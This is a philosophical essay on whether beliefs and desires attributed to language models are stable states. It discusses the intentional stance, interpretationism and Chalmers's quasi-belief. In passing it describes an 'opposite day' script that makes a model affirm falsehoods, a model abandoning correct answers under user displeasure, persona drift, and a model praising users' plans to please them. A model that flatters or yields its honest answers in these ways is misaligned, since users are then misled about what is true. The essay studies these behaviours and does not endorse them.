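# Whether beliefs and desires attributed to language models describe stable psychological states

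## What it means to say that a language model believes or wants something

Language models are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People who use or study these programs often explain their output in psychological terms. A programmer might say that the model thinks a file is missing, or a researcher might write that it wants to please the user. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are mental states directed at a proposition, such as the proposition that it will rain. When people attribute beliefs and desires to each other, they are usually referring to something that lasts. Someone who believes on Monday that the shop shuts at six will usually still believe it on Tuesday, whoever asks. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the same remarks refer to anything lasting in a language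 model.

A small example shows the difficulty. A user asks a model whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and the model correctly answers no. The user then says that today is opposite day, asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question, and repeats the question about sound. The model now answers yes.

The question and the instruction both come from a Google DeepMind experiment that Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote a short script in which a user announces opposite day and the model agrees by replying that today is not opposite day. The script then gives two worked examples, and in one of them the model affirms that the Earth is larger than the sun. After that script, Google's model Gemma 3 got most basic science questions wrong. This may be called a context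 reversal, in which earlier text leads a model to affirm what it otherwise denies.

The model's two one-word answers about sound are compatible with three interpretations. It may have believed the correct answer and then stopped believing it. It may have believed the correct answer throughout and given the other one to oblige the user. Or it may have believed nothing either time, and "believes" is only shorthand for the last thing it printed.

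### The roles of belief and desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual definition, on which believing something means taking it to be the case. Belief in this sense requires no reflection and implies no doubt. Most people, for example, believe that they have heads. A desire is also directed at a proposition, but it differs from a belief in what philosophers call direction of fit. If a window is open, a person who believes it is shut is mistaken, but a person who wants it shut is not, and may get up and shut it.

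Many philosophers define beliefs and desires by their typical causes and effects, a view known as functionalism. Evidence produces beliefs, so looking at a red shirt in good light usually leads to the belief that it is red. Reasoning from existing beliefs produces further ones. Desires set goals, and they combine with beliefs to produce action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Her walk would not make sense if she lacked either the desire or the belief. In general, a person who wants an outcome and believes that an act would achieve it will tend to perform that act unless a stronger desire gets in the way.

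A belief therefore does not determine behaviour by itself. Two people may both believe that it is about to rain, but one takes an umbrella and the other doesn't because she likes getting wet. This was an old objection to theories that tried to reduce each belief to a set of outward behaviours. On opposite day, the model's change from no to yes could come from a changed belief about sound, or equally from the same belief and a new aim. In the second case, the model still believes that a vacuum carries no sound, but it wants to do as the user asks, so it gives the wrong answer on purpose.

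That second explanation may fit too easily, because anyone free to adjust both the belief and the desire can make sense of almost any single answer. An attribution is useful only if the same belief and desire also explain many other answers that nobody considered when making it.

### Assertion, guess and pretence

Most of what a person believes is not in mind at any given moment. Someone who finds plaid ties hideous still does while asleep, in the sense that a sleeping runner can still run a six-minute mile. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief and contrast it with an occurrent one, the thought that comes to mind on seeing a plaid tie. A person would also accept at once some things they have never considered, such as that the number of planets is less than eleven. The question about stability in language models mostly concerns standing beliefs. A single "no" in a model's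 output looks more like an occurrent belief, and may or may not reflect anything lasting.

A belief also differs from an assertion. Believing something leads people to assert it when conditions favour sincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet because conditions discourage sincerity.

A guess can have the same wording as a firm belief. The usual way to tell them apart is by degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One standard way to measure it is to find the highest price a person would pay for a ticket that is worth one dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents. A quiz contestant who picks "no" on the question about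 sound with no evidence either way would pay about 50 cents for a ticket on that answer, and a physics teacher would pay nearly a dollar.

People can also suppose or imagine that something is true, reason from it, and then drop it. A scientist may work within a theory for years without thinking it literally true, which some philosophers call acceptance. A child playing opposite day has to keep track of the true answer in order to reverse it, and nobody concludes that the child believes the reversed answer. If a language model's "yes" is a move in the game in the same sense, it does not show that the model lacks the true belief, and may even be evidence that the model has it. Whether the "yes" is such a move depends partly on how the model arrives at it.

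### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number attached, its weight, and the weights together determine what output the network computes from a given input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how the weights get their values. The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training shows it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights little by little so that it becomes better at predicting each token from the ones before. What the network computes is therefore a probability for every possible next token:

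P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The tokens to the right of the bar are the context, the text that the model has received and produced so far. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. This picking, called sampling, is usually partly random. If "No" has a probability of 97 per cent and "Yes" 3 per cent (invented figures), about three runs in a hundred will begin with the wrong word, even though the model hasn't changed. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. A single "Yes" is therefore poor evidence about anything lasting, so careful experimenters repeat the question many times or look at the probabilities themselves.

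In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed during a conversation. When the model answers no and then yes about sound, the same network has computed the probability of "Yes" twice, first after the question alone and then after the opposite-day text and the question. If the model has a belief about sound and that belief is in the weights, the announcement of opposite day cannot have changed it. The belief might instead belong to an instance, meaning the weights together with one particular context, in which case it could well have changed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list another candidate from the recent literature, the model while it takes on a particular persona, meaning a character with its own manner and apparent opinions.

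A chatbot gets its persona in the later stages of training. A base model, trained only to predict text, continues whatever it receives in some plausible way, so it may follow a question with more questions. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the first stage teaches a model to simulate many characters and that the later stages bring out and refine one of them, the Assistant. In the plain-language account of Anthropic's proposal, the user's message fills one turn of a dialogue and the language model completes the Assistant's turn, much as it would complete a story. This is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it. Whether or not it is right, opposite day sets two of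 the trained tendencies against each other, because the honest answer is no but obliging the user means answering yes.

The task a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system learned to do, and later training changes the task anyway. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens and so cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. The mechanics of a language model do not establish that it has beliefs either, but they show which parts of it can change during a conversation.

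### Four kinds of stability

Critics who call a model's opinions unstable may have quite different failures in mind.

People who doubt that a language model believes something may mean that its answer depends on the wording. A model that denies that sound travels through a vacuum should also deny that an astronaut floating outside a space station could hear it explode. If it says the astronaut could hear the explosion, its "belief" looks like a reaction to a phrase. Millière and Buckner cite the way outputs vary across prompts as a main reason to doubt that language models have stable belief-like states.

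They may also mean a gap between what the model says and what it does. In Smolin and Wilder's example, a model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent and then refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. A winning bet at those odds earns two dollars for every dollar staked, so at 60 per cent the average profit is 80 cents per dollar (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1). Anyone who believed the figure and wanted the money would accept.

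There is some evidence that a belief instilled by training affects what a model does as well as what it says. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to express beliefs such as being worthless or being worthy, in a single setting where each model played an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. In other settings, the models still chose the trained belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. Models trained to believe they were worthless also stated a need of their own less often than those trained to believe they were worthy, by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, while the other pairs of beliefs shifted this measure by 0.6 to 7.9 points. However, confidence and giving up on hard problems depended on whether the belief was positive or negative, regardless of which belief it was, and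 models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, contrary to the prediction. The particular belief therefore explains some of the models' conduct, but a good deal of it followed something more like a general mood.

People fail this test too. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) considers someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He argues that this person's passing judgement differs from their standing belief, which is in an in-between state. If such a mismatch does not show that a person has no belief at all, it need not show this about a model either.

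A model may also give consistent answers across different wordings, and act consistently with them, at the start of a conversation but drift as it goes on. Suppose that it denies that sound can cross a vacuum, spends forty messages helping with a space opera full of roaring engines, and then says that sound can cross a vacuum when the user asks in earnest, although nobody told it to say so or argued for it. The Assistant character can shift in a similar way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces this persona to a direction in the network's internal activity. It calls a model's position along that direction "somewhat fragile" and reports that deliberate prompting and certain kinds of ordinary conversation can push the model away from the Assistant.

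Stability under challenge is a separate property. A user may reply to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I'm fairly certain that it does", and the model may apologise and change its answer, even though the user has expressed only displeasure and offered no argument. A model might resist this pressure but still drift over forty friendly messages, or it might do the reverse.

### Why a change of answer can be a good sign

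A change in a model's answer does not by itself count against its having a belief. Evidence is supposed to change beliefs, and some philosophers hold that only something that can revise its beliefs rationally can have beliefs. Suppose the user had explained that the "vacuum" was a laboratory chamber whose seal had failed, letting air in. The right answer would then be "yes, sound can travel through it." A model that still answered no would be stable, but it would look less like a believer because it had not responded to the evidence.

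Unlike the news about the seal, the announcement of opposite day contains no information about sound, so it gives a reason to say something different but not to think it. The space opera and the displeased user give no reason to think differently either. A change in response to any of these three therefore needs an explanation other than learning, perhaps a new aim, a pretence, or the absence of any settled view to begin with.

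However, few beliefs, even in people, would pass a test that required perfect consistency and perfect revision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes political and religious convictions that hardly respond to evidence, and theories that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their self-image. Some psychologists also think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so that correcting one leaves a related one unchanged.

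### Four positions

How stable a belief must be, and where that stability must be found, depends on what a belief is. The debate over language models has four main positions on that question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. On his view, a system that this strategy predicts well enough has the beliefs and desires it is treated as having. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, keeps the behavioural test but uses it to define quasi-belief and quasi-desire, which leave open whether the system has real beliefs and desires. A more demanding view requires an inner state that represents the world and guides action as a belief does. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines this requirement and finds the evidence from models playing games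 suggestive but not decisive. On the role-play view, which Murray Shanahan, one of Lampinen's co-authors, has done most to develop, the model is playing a part, and the "no" and the "yes" about sound are both lines that suit the part it is playing at the time.

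## The intentional stance: belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

Dennett's account of belief in *True Believers* (1981) starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as astronomers do to predict eclipses. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the setting, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, though the prediction fails if the clock has a fault. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the design as well.

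Dennett described how to predict behaviour from the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. These are roughly the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out which desires it ought to have, starting with survival, food and comfort if it is a living thing. Finally, the predictor expects the agent to do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. People usually reason this way when they play chess against a computer. A player may know nothing about the program, but she assumes that it knows the position and wants to win, so she expects it to take an undefended queen.

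The same steps work on the question about sound. A chatbot's training text included a lot of elementary physics, so it ought to believe that sound cannot cross a vacuum. Its makers trained it to be helpful, so it ought to want to tell the user the truth. It should therefore answer no. The predictor can work this out without knowing any of the numbers in the network, but she cannot predict the exact wording. Dennett admitted that the intentional stance has the same limit with people. It may well show which side a politician will take in a speech, but not the words he will use.

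Dennett's theory of belief turns this method of prediction into an account of what believers are. It holds that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable by the method. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes a later version, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. Philosophers call the general theory interpretationism. It is close to dispositionalism, the view that a belief is a set of tendencies to act and react in certain ways. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationism puts more emphasis on interpretation, but shares with some versions of dispositionalism the idea that the conditions for having a belief are publicly observable. The paper gives the example of an artificial agent that plans a Valentine's Day party. An observer can make sense of its many separate acts by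 supposing that it wants the party to succeed and has beliefs about its world.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that even if having beliefs depends on how well a system can be predicted, it does not depend on who is doing the predicting. On his account, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may get some items wrong, but the pattern is still real if the description and a list of corrections are together shorter than the full list.

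Suppose that a researcher asks a model 1,024 yes-or-no questions about elementary science and wants to send the answers to a colleague, who has the questions and a good textbook. Each answer takes one bit (a single 0 or 1), so the full list takes 1,024 bits. Suppose also that the model got all but 30 right. The researcher can then send a short rule, "it gave the textbook answer except on these", followed by the numbers of the 30 exceptions. Allow 100 bits for the rule. Picking out one question from 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The total is:

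100 + (30 × 10) = 400 bits

The colleague can rebuild every answer from a message less than half as long as the list. With this simple code, the message is no shorter than the list once there are 93 errors. A more efficient code would still save space with more errors, but if the model got about 512 answers wrong, no better than tossing a coin, the textbook would not help describe its answers.

"The model believes what the textbook says" predicts the model's answers, just as the researcher's rule does. Unlike a list of past answers, it also applies to questions nobody has asked yet.

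Dennett illustrated the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which fixed rules switch each cell on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly by applying these rules to every cell at every step. But some shapes of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid at a steady rate. Someone who spots a glider can say at once where it will be in four hundred steps, and will be wrong only if it runs into something. Gliders are not part of the rules, but someone who ignored gliders would miss a real regularity. Dennett thought beliefs were real in the same way, and called this position mild realism.

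List finds even this too dependent on interpreters. He proposes treating successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that its holder can drive, but having the licence is not what makes them able to drive. The distinction matters mainly in the odd cases that critics have constructed, where a system is predictable for the wrong reasons.

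### Charity

Interpreters also need a rule against fanciful attributions, since they can find some combination of beliefs and desires to fit almost any answer. Smolin and Wilder give a mathematical version of this problem, noting that if nothing restricts how a belief may lead to action, a single number standing for the belief could encode any behaviour.

Donald Davidson's restriction was the principle of charity. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. His example is Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. An interpreter who notices this will conclude that the sentence means that it is raining, but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he might believe anything, his accepting the sentence would not show what it means. She therefore has to interpret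 him as mostly right and mostly consistent by her own standards. Davidson thought this charity was not optional, because a creature that nobody could interpret in this way would have no beliefs at all.

David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's charity makes more room for mistakes. The interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that she would have had with his evidence and upbringing, including the errors. (Lewis also thought that beliefs were inner states that cause behaviour, so he was not an interpretationist of Dennett's kind.) His version of charity suits language models better. A model's counterpart to upbringing is its training text, which contains popular myths alongside the corrections, so a sensible interpreter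 would expect the model to have picked up some of the myths.

Stephen Stich objected that people are often irrational in ways that no ideal of rationality predicts. A boy at a lemonade stand may give the wrong change even though he knows the price, sees the coin and wants to be fair. Dennett answered that the intentional stance fails in such cases and we have to switch to the design stance, as we would with a faulty clock. For example, the design of early chatbots explains why they often miscounted the letters in a word, since they received tokens rather than letters. These mistakes do not show that the boy or the chatbot has no beliefs. However, if such mistakes made up most of their behaviour, the intentional stance would predict little of it.

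### Novel names as evidence of intention

The argument from language models' use of new names comes from *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024). The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism, and they begin with it as a rival to the idea that language models have beliefs. On this view, a model's words have meaning only in the way a photocopy's do. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, the copied name still refers to Shakespeare because the biographer's original did.

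Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can be true even though language models write sentences that nobody has written before. They imagine a crude program that replaces each name in a sentence with another at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it still has a meaning, which comes from the names and sentence structure that the program copied. Language models reuse human text in a far more complicated way, but the same explanation could cover most of what they write.

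New names are harder to explain if a language model's words get their reference only from the people who wrote its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the model cannot have copied the reference from a person who did.

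Bibliotechnists could look for some other person whose intentions gave the name its reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers in later training. But models that have not had this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- The model's creators, who may have intended its words to have their usual meanings. But one team might build a model for conversation and another might build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first model's words meant anything.
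- The user who wrote the prompt. But the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt.
- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald think this the most promising answer, but a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has drawn in sand, and that sentence means nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts that the model would answer Paris if someone asked where Marion Starlight died. Lederman and Mahowald say that, roughly, an attribution explains behaviour well if it is simpler than the alternatives and accurate enough across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. They argue that, by this test, if interpretationism is true, the names are direct evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Even someone who is unsure about interpretationism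 should therefore become somewhat more confident that the models have these states.

The evidence is thin. Lederman and Mahowald report one answer from GPT-4, now an old model, and did not check the training text for the name Marion Starlight. They also describe a second task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and then names its parts, but they assume without testing that models would succeed. A long series of further questions about Marion Starlight would help most, because attributing an intention is only worthwhile if the answers keep fitting the same man.

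Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept the link between meaning and intention but draw the opposite conclusion. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. On their view, "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. The example should therefore persuade only people who are more confident that the name means something than that the model intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that bibliotechnists could deny that such names have any meaning, but they would then have to deny that text which appears meaningful is so.

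### Tables, puppets and thermostats

The best-known objection to interpretationism is that a system could behave just like a believer without being one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a person types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far, until the hour is up. Someone using the intentional stance could predict this machine's behaviour about as well as a person's. But Block thought the machine no more intelligent than a toaster, because it only looks up its replies.

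One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if there were only two sensible choices for each word, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations a thousand words long. That is about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real system that holds a sensible conversation for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block could accept all this, since he claimed only that such a machine is conceivable and that a definition of belief should not count it as a believer. Dennett's definition does seem to count it as one. List can say instead that the machine's conversation is good evidence of beliefs until someone discovers the lookup table inside it.

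Language models are too small to be tables of this kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just twenty tokens, far more than any network has the weights to store answers to, so a model has to compute answers to prompts that were not in its training data. Block's objection is therefore stronger against interpretationism as a definition of belief than against attributing beliefs to actual models.

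In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer contains a huge list of instructions for what a typical person would do after each possible history of stimulation. The body behaves like a person's, but Peacocke denied that it has a person's beliefs. The distance to Mars cannot be the reason, because Dennett had earlier imagined his own brain in a vat controlling his body by radio, and it is natural to say that he still has his beliefs in that situation. The interpretationist can attribute the beliefs to the body and its controller together. The same approach is sensible for a chatbot, since the phone that displays its words does none of the computing. The list of instructions raises a further problem, which is the same one that Block raised.

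Interpretationists can more easily handle a variation in which a Martian with plans of its own works the body like a puppet. An observer might predict the puppet's behaviour well for years by attributing ordinary human beliefs to it, then fail completely when the Martian's plans required something else. Someone who had attributed beliefs and aims to the Martian could have predicted both the ordinary years and the change. The better interpretation covers more circumstances, including some that haven't arisen yet.

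If a thermostat can have beliefs, the standard for belief seems too low. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold, so one could say it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to talk this way. Lederman and Mahowald report that he thought such talk straightforward but not very useful for transparent machines like thermostats, and most useful for machines whose workings are opaque. Dennett's own example was a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone could have predicted that already. Similarly, anyone who knows that a thermostat closes a switch below 20 degrees can predict everything that the talk of beliefs predicts.

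*The intentional stance, LLMs edition*, a forum post, makes the same point about a hammer but argues that language models are different because their outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a human agent's, so the design stance is not enough to predict them. This doesn't follow, because Block's machine would also produce indistinguishable outputs and its design explains it completely. A better reason is that nobody can in practice work out a model's answer from its design. The description "a neural network that computes the probability of the next token" applies equally to a model that answers no about sound and to one that answers yes.

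### Rival interpretations

Two interpretations may also fit the same behaviour. Davidson thought that this was often harmless and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers record the same facts. But suppose that a model praises its users' business plans more than the plans deserve. It might believe that the plans are good and be honest, or believe that they are poor and want to please. Both interpretations fit the praise, but they predict different responses if a user presents the same plan as a competitor's and asks for its weaknesses. If the model then calls the plan hopeless, the second interpretation has predicted better.

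More behaviour usually makes it easier to choose between interpretations. Experimenters can test a language model more thoroughly than a person, because they can run the same conversation a hundred times from the same starting point and change one word. Dennett compared interpretation to a crossword, since a tiny puzzle with two solutions is easy to make but a large one is very hard. Still, he accepted in *Real Patterns* that two interpreters might find different patterns, each wrong in different places, and that no deeper fact need settle which had found the real beliefs. To someone who thinks there must be a fact about what the model believes, this looks like abandoning the idea of belief. Dennett replied in effect that the facts about patterns are all the facts there are, and that in ordinary cases they leave little room for disagreement.

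### "It only predicts likely text"

A critic may say that we already have a good alternative to the intentional stance for language models: the model produces text that is likely given its training and the context. This description is true of every answer, including the mistakes, and it involves no beliefs.

The critic's description does not yield a prediction until she works out which text is likely. She could do this exactly by running the network, but that takes an enormous calculation for each token. Otherwise she has to judge what a well-informed and helpful person would write in reply to a question about sound in a vacuum, which involves thinking about what such a person would believe and want. Her description is therefore accurate but hard to use without the intentional stance.

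Dennett discussed a similar case in *True Believers*, where he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman on the telephone hears that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian could make the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle, and would be astonished that the human managed it without the calculation. But the Martian would miss that the two men and the wine would still have arrived if the husband had taken a different road or a different car. In the same way, if a user asked the question about sound in French, or misspelled "vacuum", the numbers inside the network would change but the answer would still be no. List argues on similar grounds that a correct description of the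 algorithm does not make a description in terms of beliefs and goals incorrect, just as a correct description of neurons does not make one incorrect for people.

A stronger version of the objection is that someone interpreting a chatbot may be predicting a character and attributing the character's beliefs to the machine. A viewer can predict a film character's next move by attributing beliefs to the character, but nobody concludes that the projector believes anything. The comparison is imperfect because a film plays the same scene whatever the audience says, while a chatbot answers new questions. But it shows that good predictions may not settle whether the beliefs belong to the machine or the character, and the role-play view starts from that question.

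### DeVita's charge of over-attribution

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), accepts that interpretationism produces coherent accounts of what artificial systems do, but objects that it attributes too much to them. One could explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying it wants to survey the flat for dust, but he thinks this explanation does not match what is really going on. Words like "believe" and "want" usually refer to states of living creatures with brains, and using them for language models suggests that the models have the same kinds of states. Philosophers don't even agree about what these states are in people, so the meanings of the words are also unsettled when applied to models.

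DeVita also explains why people make these attributions so easily. People evolved to work out the thoughts of other people, whose brains resemble their own, and a fluent machine wrongly triggers the same ability. He cites research in which people attributed more of a mind to ChatGPT after as few as three exposures to its output.

Interpretationists can agree with that last point. The urge to see a mind in a chatbot is not evidence that it has one, and they test an attribution by whether it predicts what the chatbot does. They are less ready to accept the rest. DeVita would be right that language models have no beliefs if "belief" meant a state of a living brain by definition, but interpretationists deny that it does. His objection works better as a warning about what readers are likely to infer. Someone who hears that a model wants to help may well imagine that it has feelings and a life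 outside the conversation, and the evidence for the attribution supports neither. Chalmers's quasi-belief is one attempt to keep the predictions without implying these things, although DeVita thinks it leaves the explanations hollow.

DeVita proposes describing the models in neutral terms, using diagrams he calls cognitive graphs. He replaces belief with a "B-state", in which the system matches a query against information from its training and produces an output with a degree of certainty from 0 to 1. For desire, the system also ranks the possible outputs by some goal. This avoids psychological words, but so far it predicts very little. A B-state concerns the answer to one query, whereas attributing a belief about sound also covers the astronaut outside the space station and whatever else depends on that belief. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect the graphs to what happens inside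 real models, and he allows that the results may agree with explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs.

### How much stability interpretation needs

For an interpretationist, a model has beliefs only if its behaviour is regular enough for the intentional stance to predict it better than rival approaches do, judged on simplicity as well as accuracy. A belief need not be an item stored in the network that persists from one conversation to the next. This standard allows many failures, though it matters how they are distributed.

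Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question about sound in 1,024 different contexts, and it answers no in all but 60. If the 60 exceptions have nothing in common, recording them at 10 bits each adds 600 bits to the 100-bit rule. The total of 700 is still shorter than the full list of answers, but not by much. If the exceptions are exactly the contexts in which the user is playing opposite day, the extra clause "except when the user has asked for opposites" covers them all. That clause might take 50 bits, for a total of 150. The model says yes equally often in both cases, but in the second, someone who knew its beliefs and aims could have predicted when it would.

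If the model's answer depended on a stray comma or the order of the options, the researcher might predict it better from those details than from a belief. An interpretationist should then stop saying that the model has a view about sound, even if it gives the right answer most of the time.

The range of contexts in which a belief predicts behaviour also matters. *Tools, agents, and sycophantic things*, another forum post, treats each conversation as a separate subject for the intentional stance, with no self that continues from one to the next. On this view, a belief that predicts a model's answers for an hour and then disappears is enough to interpret that hour. "Claude believes that sound cannot cross a vacuum" normally means more than this, and needs support from many conversations with different users. In either case, adding a new desire to explain each surprise doesn't make the description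 of the model's behaviour any shorter, because each desire takes about as many words to state as the exception it explains.

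## Chalmers's proposal: quasi-belief and quasi-desire

Interpretationism supports attributing beliefs to language models only if being predictable as a believer is enough to make something a believer. Chalmers, who calls the theory interpretivism, says most philosophers think it is not enough. In his 2025 manuscript *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he keeps the interpretationist's method of identifying beliefs but drops the claim that the states identified this way are beliefs.

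When Chalmers works on a puzzle with a language model, he finds it natural to suppose that the model wants to help and believes its answer is the solution. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes him as saying that he has also received hundreds of emails from people who have talked to a chatbot at length. They often say that a new being with its own beliefs and projects has gradually emerged in their conversations, and they are often convinced that it is conscious. Anyone who wants to discuss these apparent beliefs without accepting that the chatbot is conscious needs terms that don't imply consciousness.

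### A stipulation in place of a theory

On Chalmers's definition, a system quasi-believes a proposition p when it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p (according to an appropriate interpretation scheme)". It quasi-desires p when it is behaviorally interpretable as desiring p, again according to an appropriate scheme.

An interpretationist would define belief itself in these words. The two positions differ only in what they use the words for:

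- **Interpretationism:** to believe that p is to be interpretable as believing that p.
- **Chalmers:** "quasi-believes that p" will mean "is interpretable as believing that p".

Interpretationism is a theory of belief and desire, which people already talk about, so a counterexample can refute it. Block's proposed counterexample is an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a store of every sensible conversation. Chalmers is introducing a new term, which a counterexample cannot refute, though the term may turn out to be useless. He can say that Block's machine quasi-believes that sound cannot cross a vacuum without saying whether it believes anything.

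Chalmers had already made a similar proposal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observed that people usually understand beliefs as mental states, which only a system with a mind could have, but that it is less controversial to say that a machine has models or goals. He proposed a wider class of "generalized propositional attitudes" that even a thermostat might have, since it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He noted that Schwitzgebel had coined "belief*" in 2023 to avoid questions about consciousness.

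Quasi-belief has weaker requirements than that earlier proposal. The thermostat in Chalmers's example contains something that stands for the temperature, whereas a system can have a quasi-belief based on its behaviour alone. This does not make Chalmers a behaviourist about belief. In the earlier paper, Chalmers described how programmes like Lewis's, which use all the physical facts, had gradually replaced attempts to work out people's attitudes from behaviour alone.

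### What a quasi-belief can explain

Chalmers thinks that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can explain behavior in some of the main ways that beliefs and desires do, even if they aren't genuine beliefs and desires. For example, if a model quasi-desires to do the most helpful thing it can, and quasi-believes that giving a certain solution would be most helpful, then other things being equal, it will give that solution.

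This has the same form as the explanation of Sydney's walk to the fridge. *AI Wellbeing* sets out that form with two definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone desires P if they tend to act in ways that would bring P about if their beliefs were true. They believe P if they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so an observer has to attribute a belief and a desire together and test the pair against behaviour. Stalnaker was defining real belief and desire, but the pairing works equally well for quasi-belief and quasi-desire.

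For example, a user might ask a model for a script that installs some software, and the model might write commands that work on Linux but not on a Mac. An observer can attribute to the model the quasi-belief that the user's computer runs Linux and the quasi-desire that the script should work. From these, the observer can predict which folders the script will use and what the model will say if the user asks which system the script is for. If the user then mentions that the computer is a MacBook, the quasi-belief should change, along with the commands, folders and answers. People who disagree about whether the model has a mind can still agree on these attributions and predictions.

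However, the explanation would be empty if "the model quasi-believes that the computer runs Linux" meant only that the model had written Linux commands. It would be like the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. Any quasi-belief that covered only one answer would have the same problem. The Linux example avoids it because the same attribution also covers the folders, the later answers and the response to news of the MacBook.

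### Why Chalmers calls these states cheap

Chalmers admits that a system can easily have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, even without any mental states. His example is a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) that carries a map. An observer could interpret its behaviour by saying that it believes the flat occupies a certain space and wants to cross that space.

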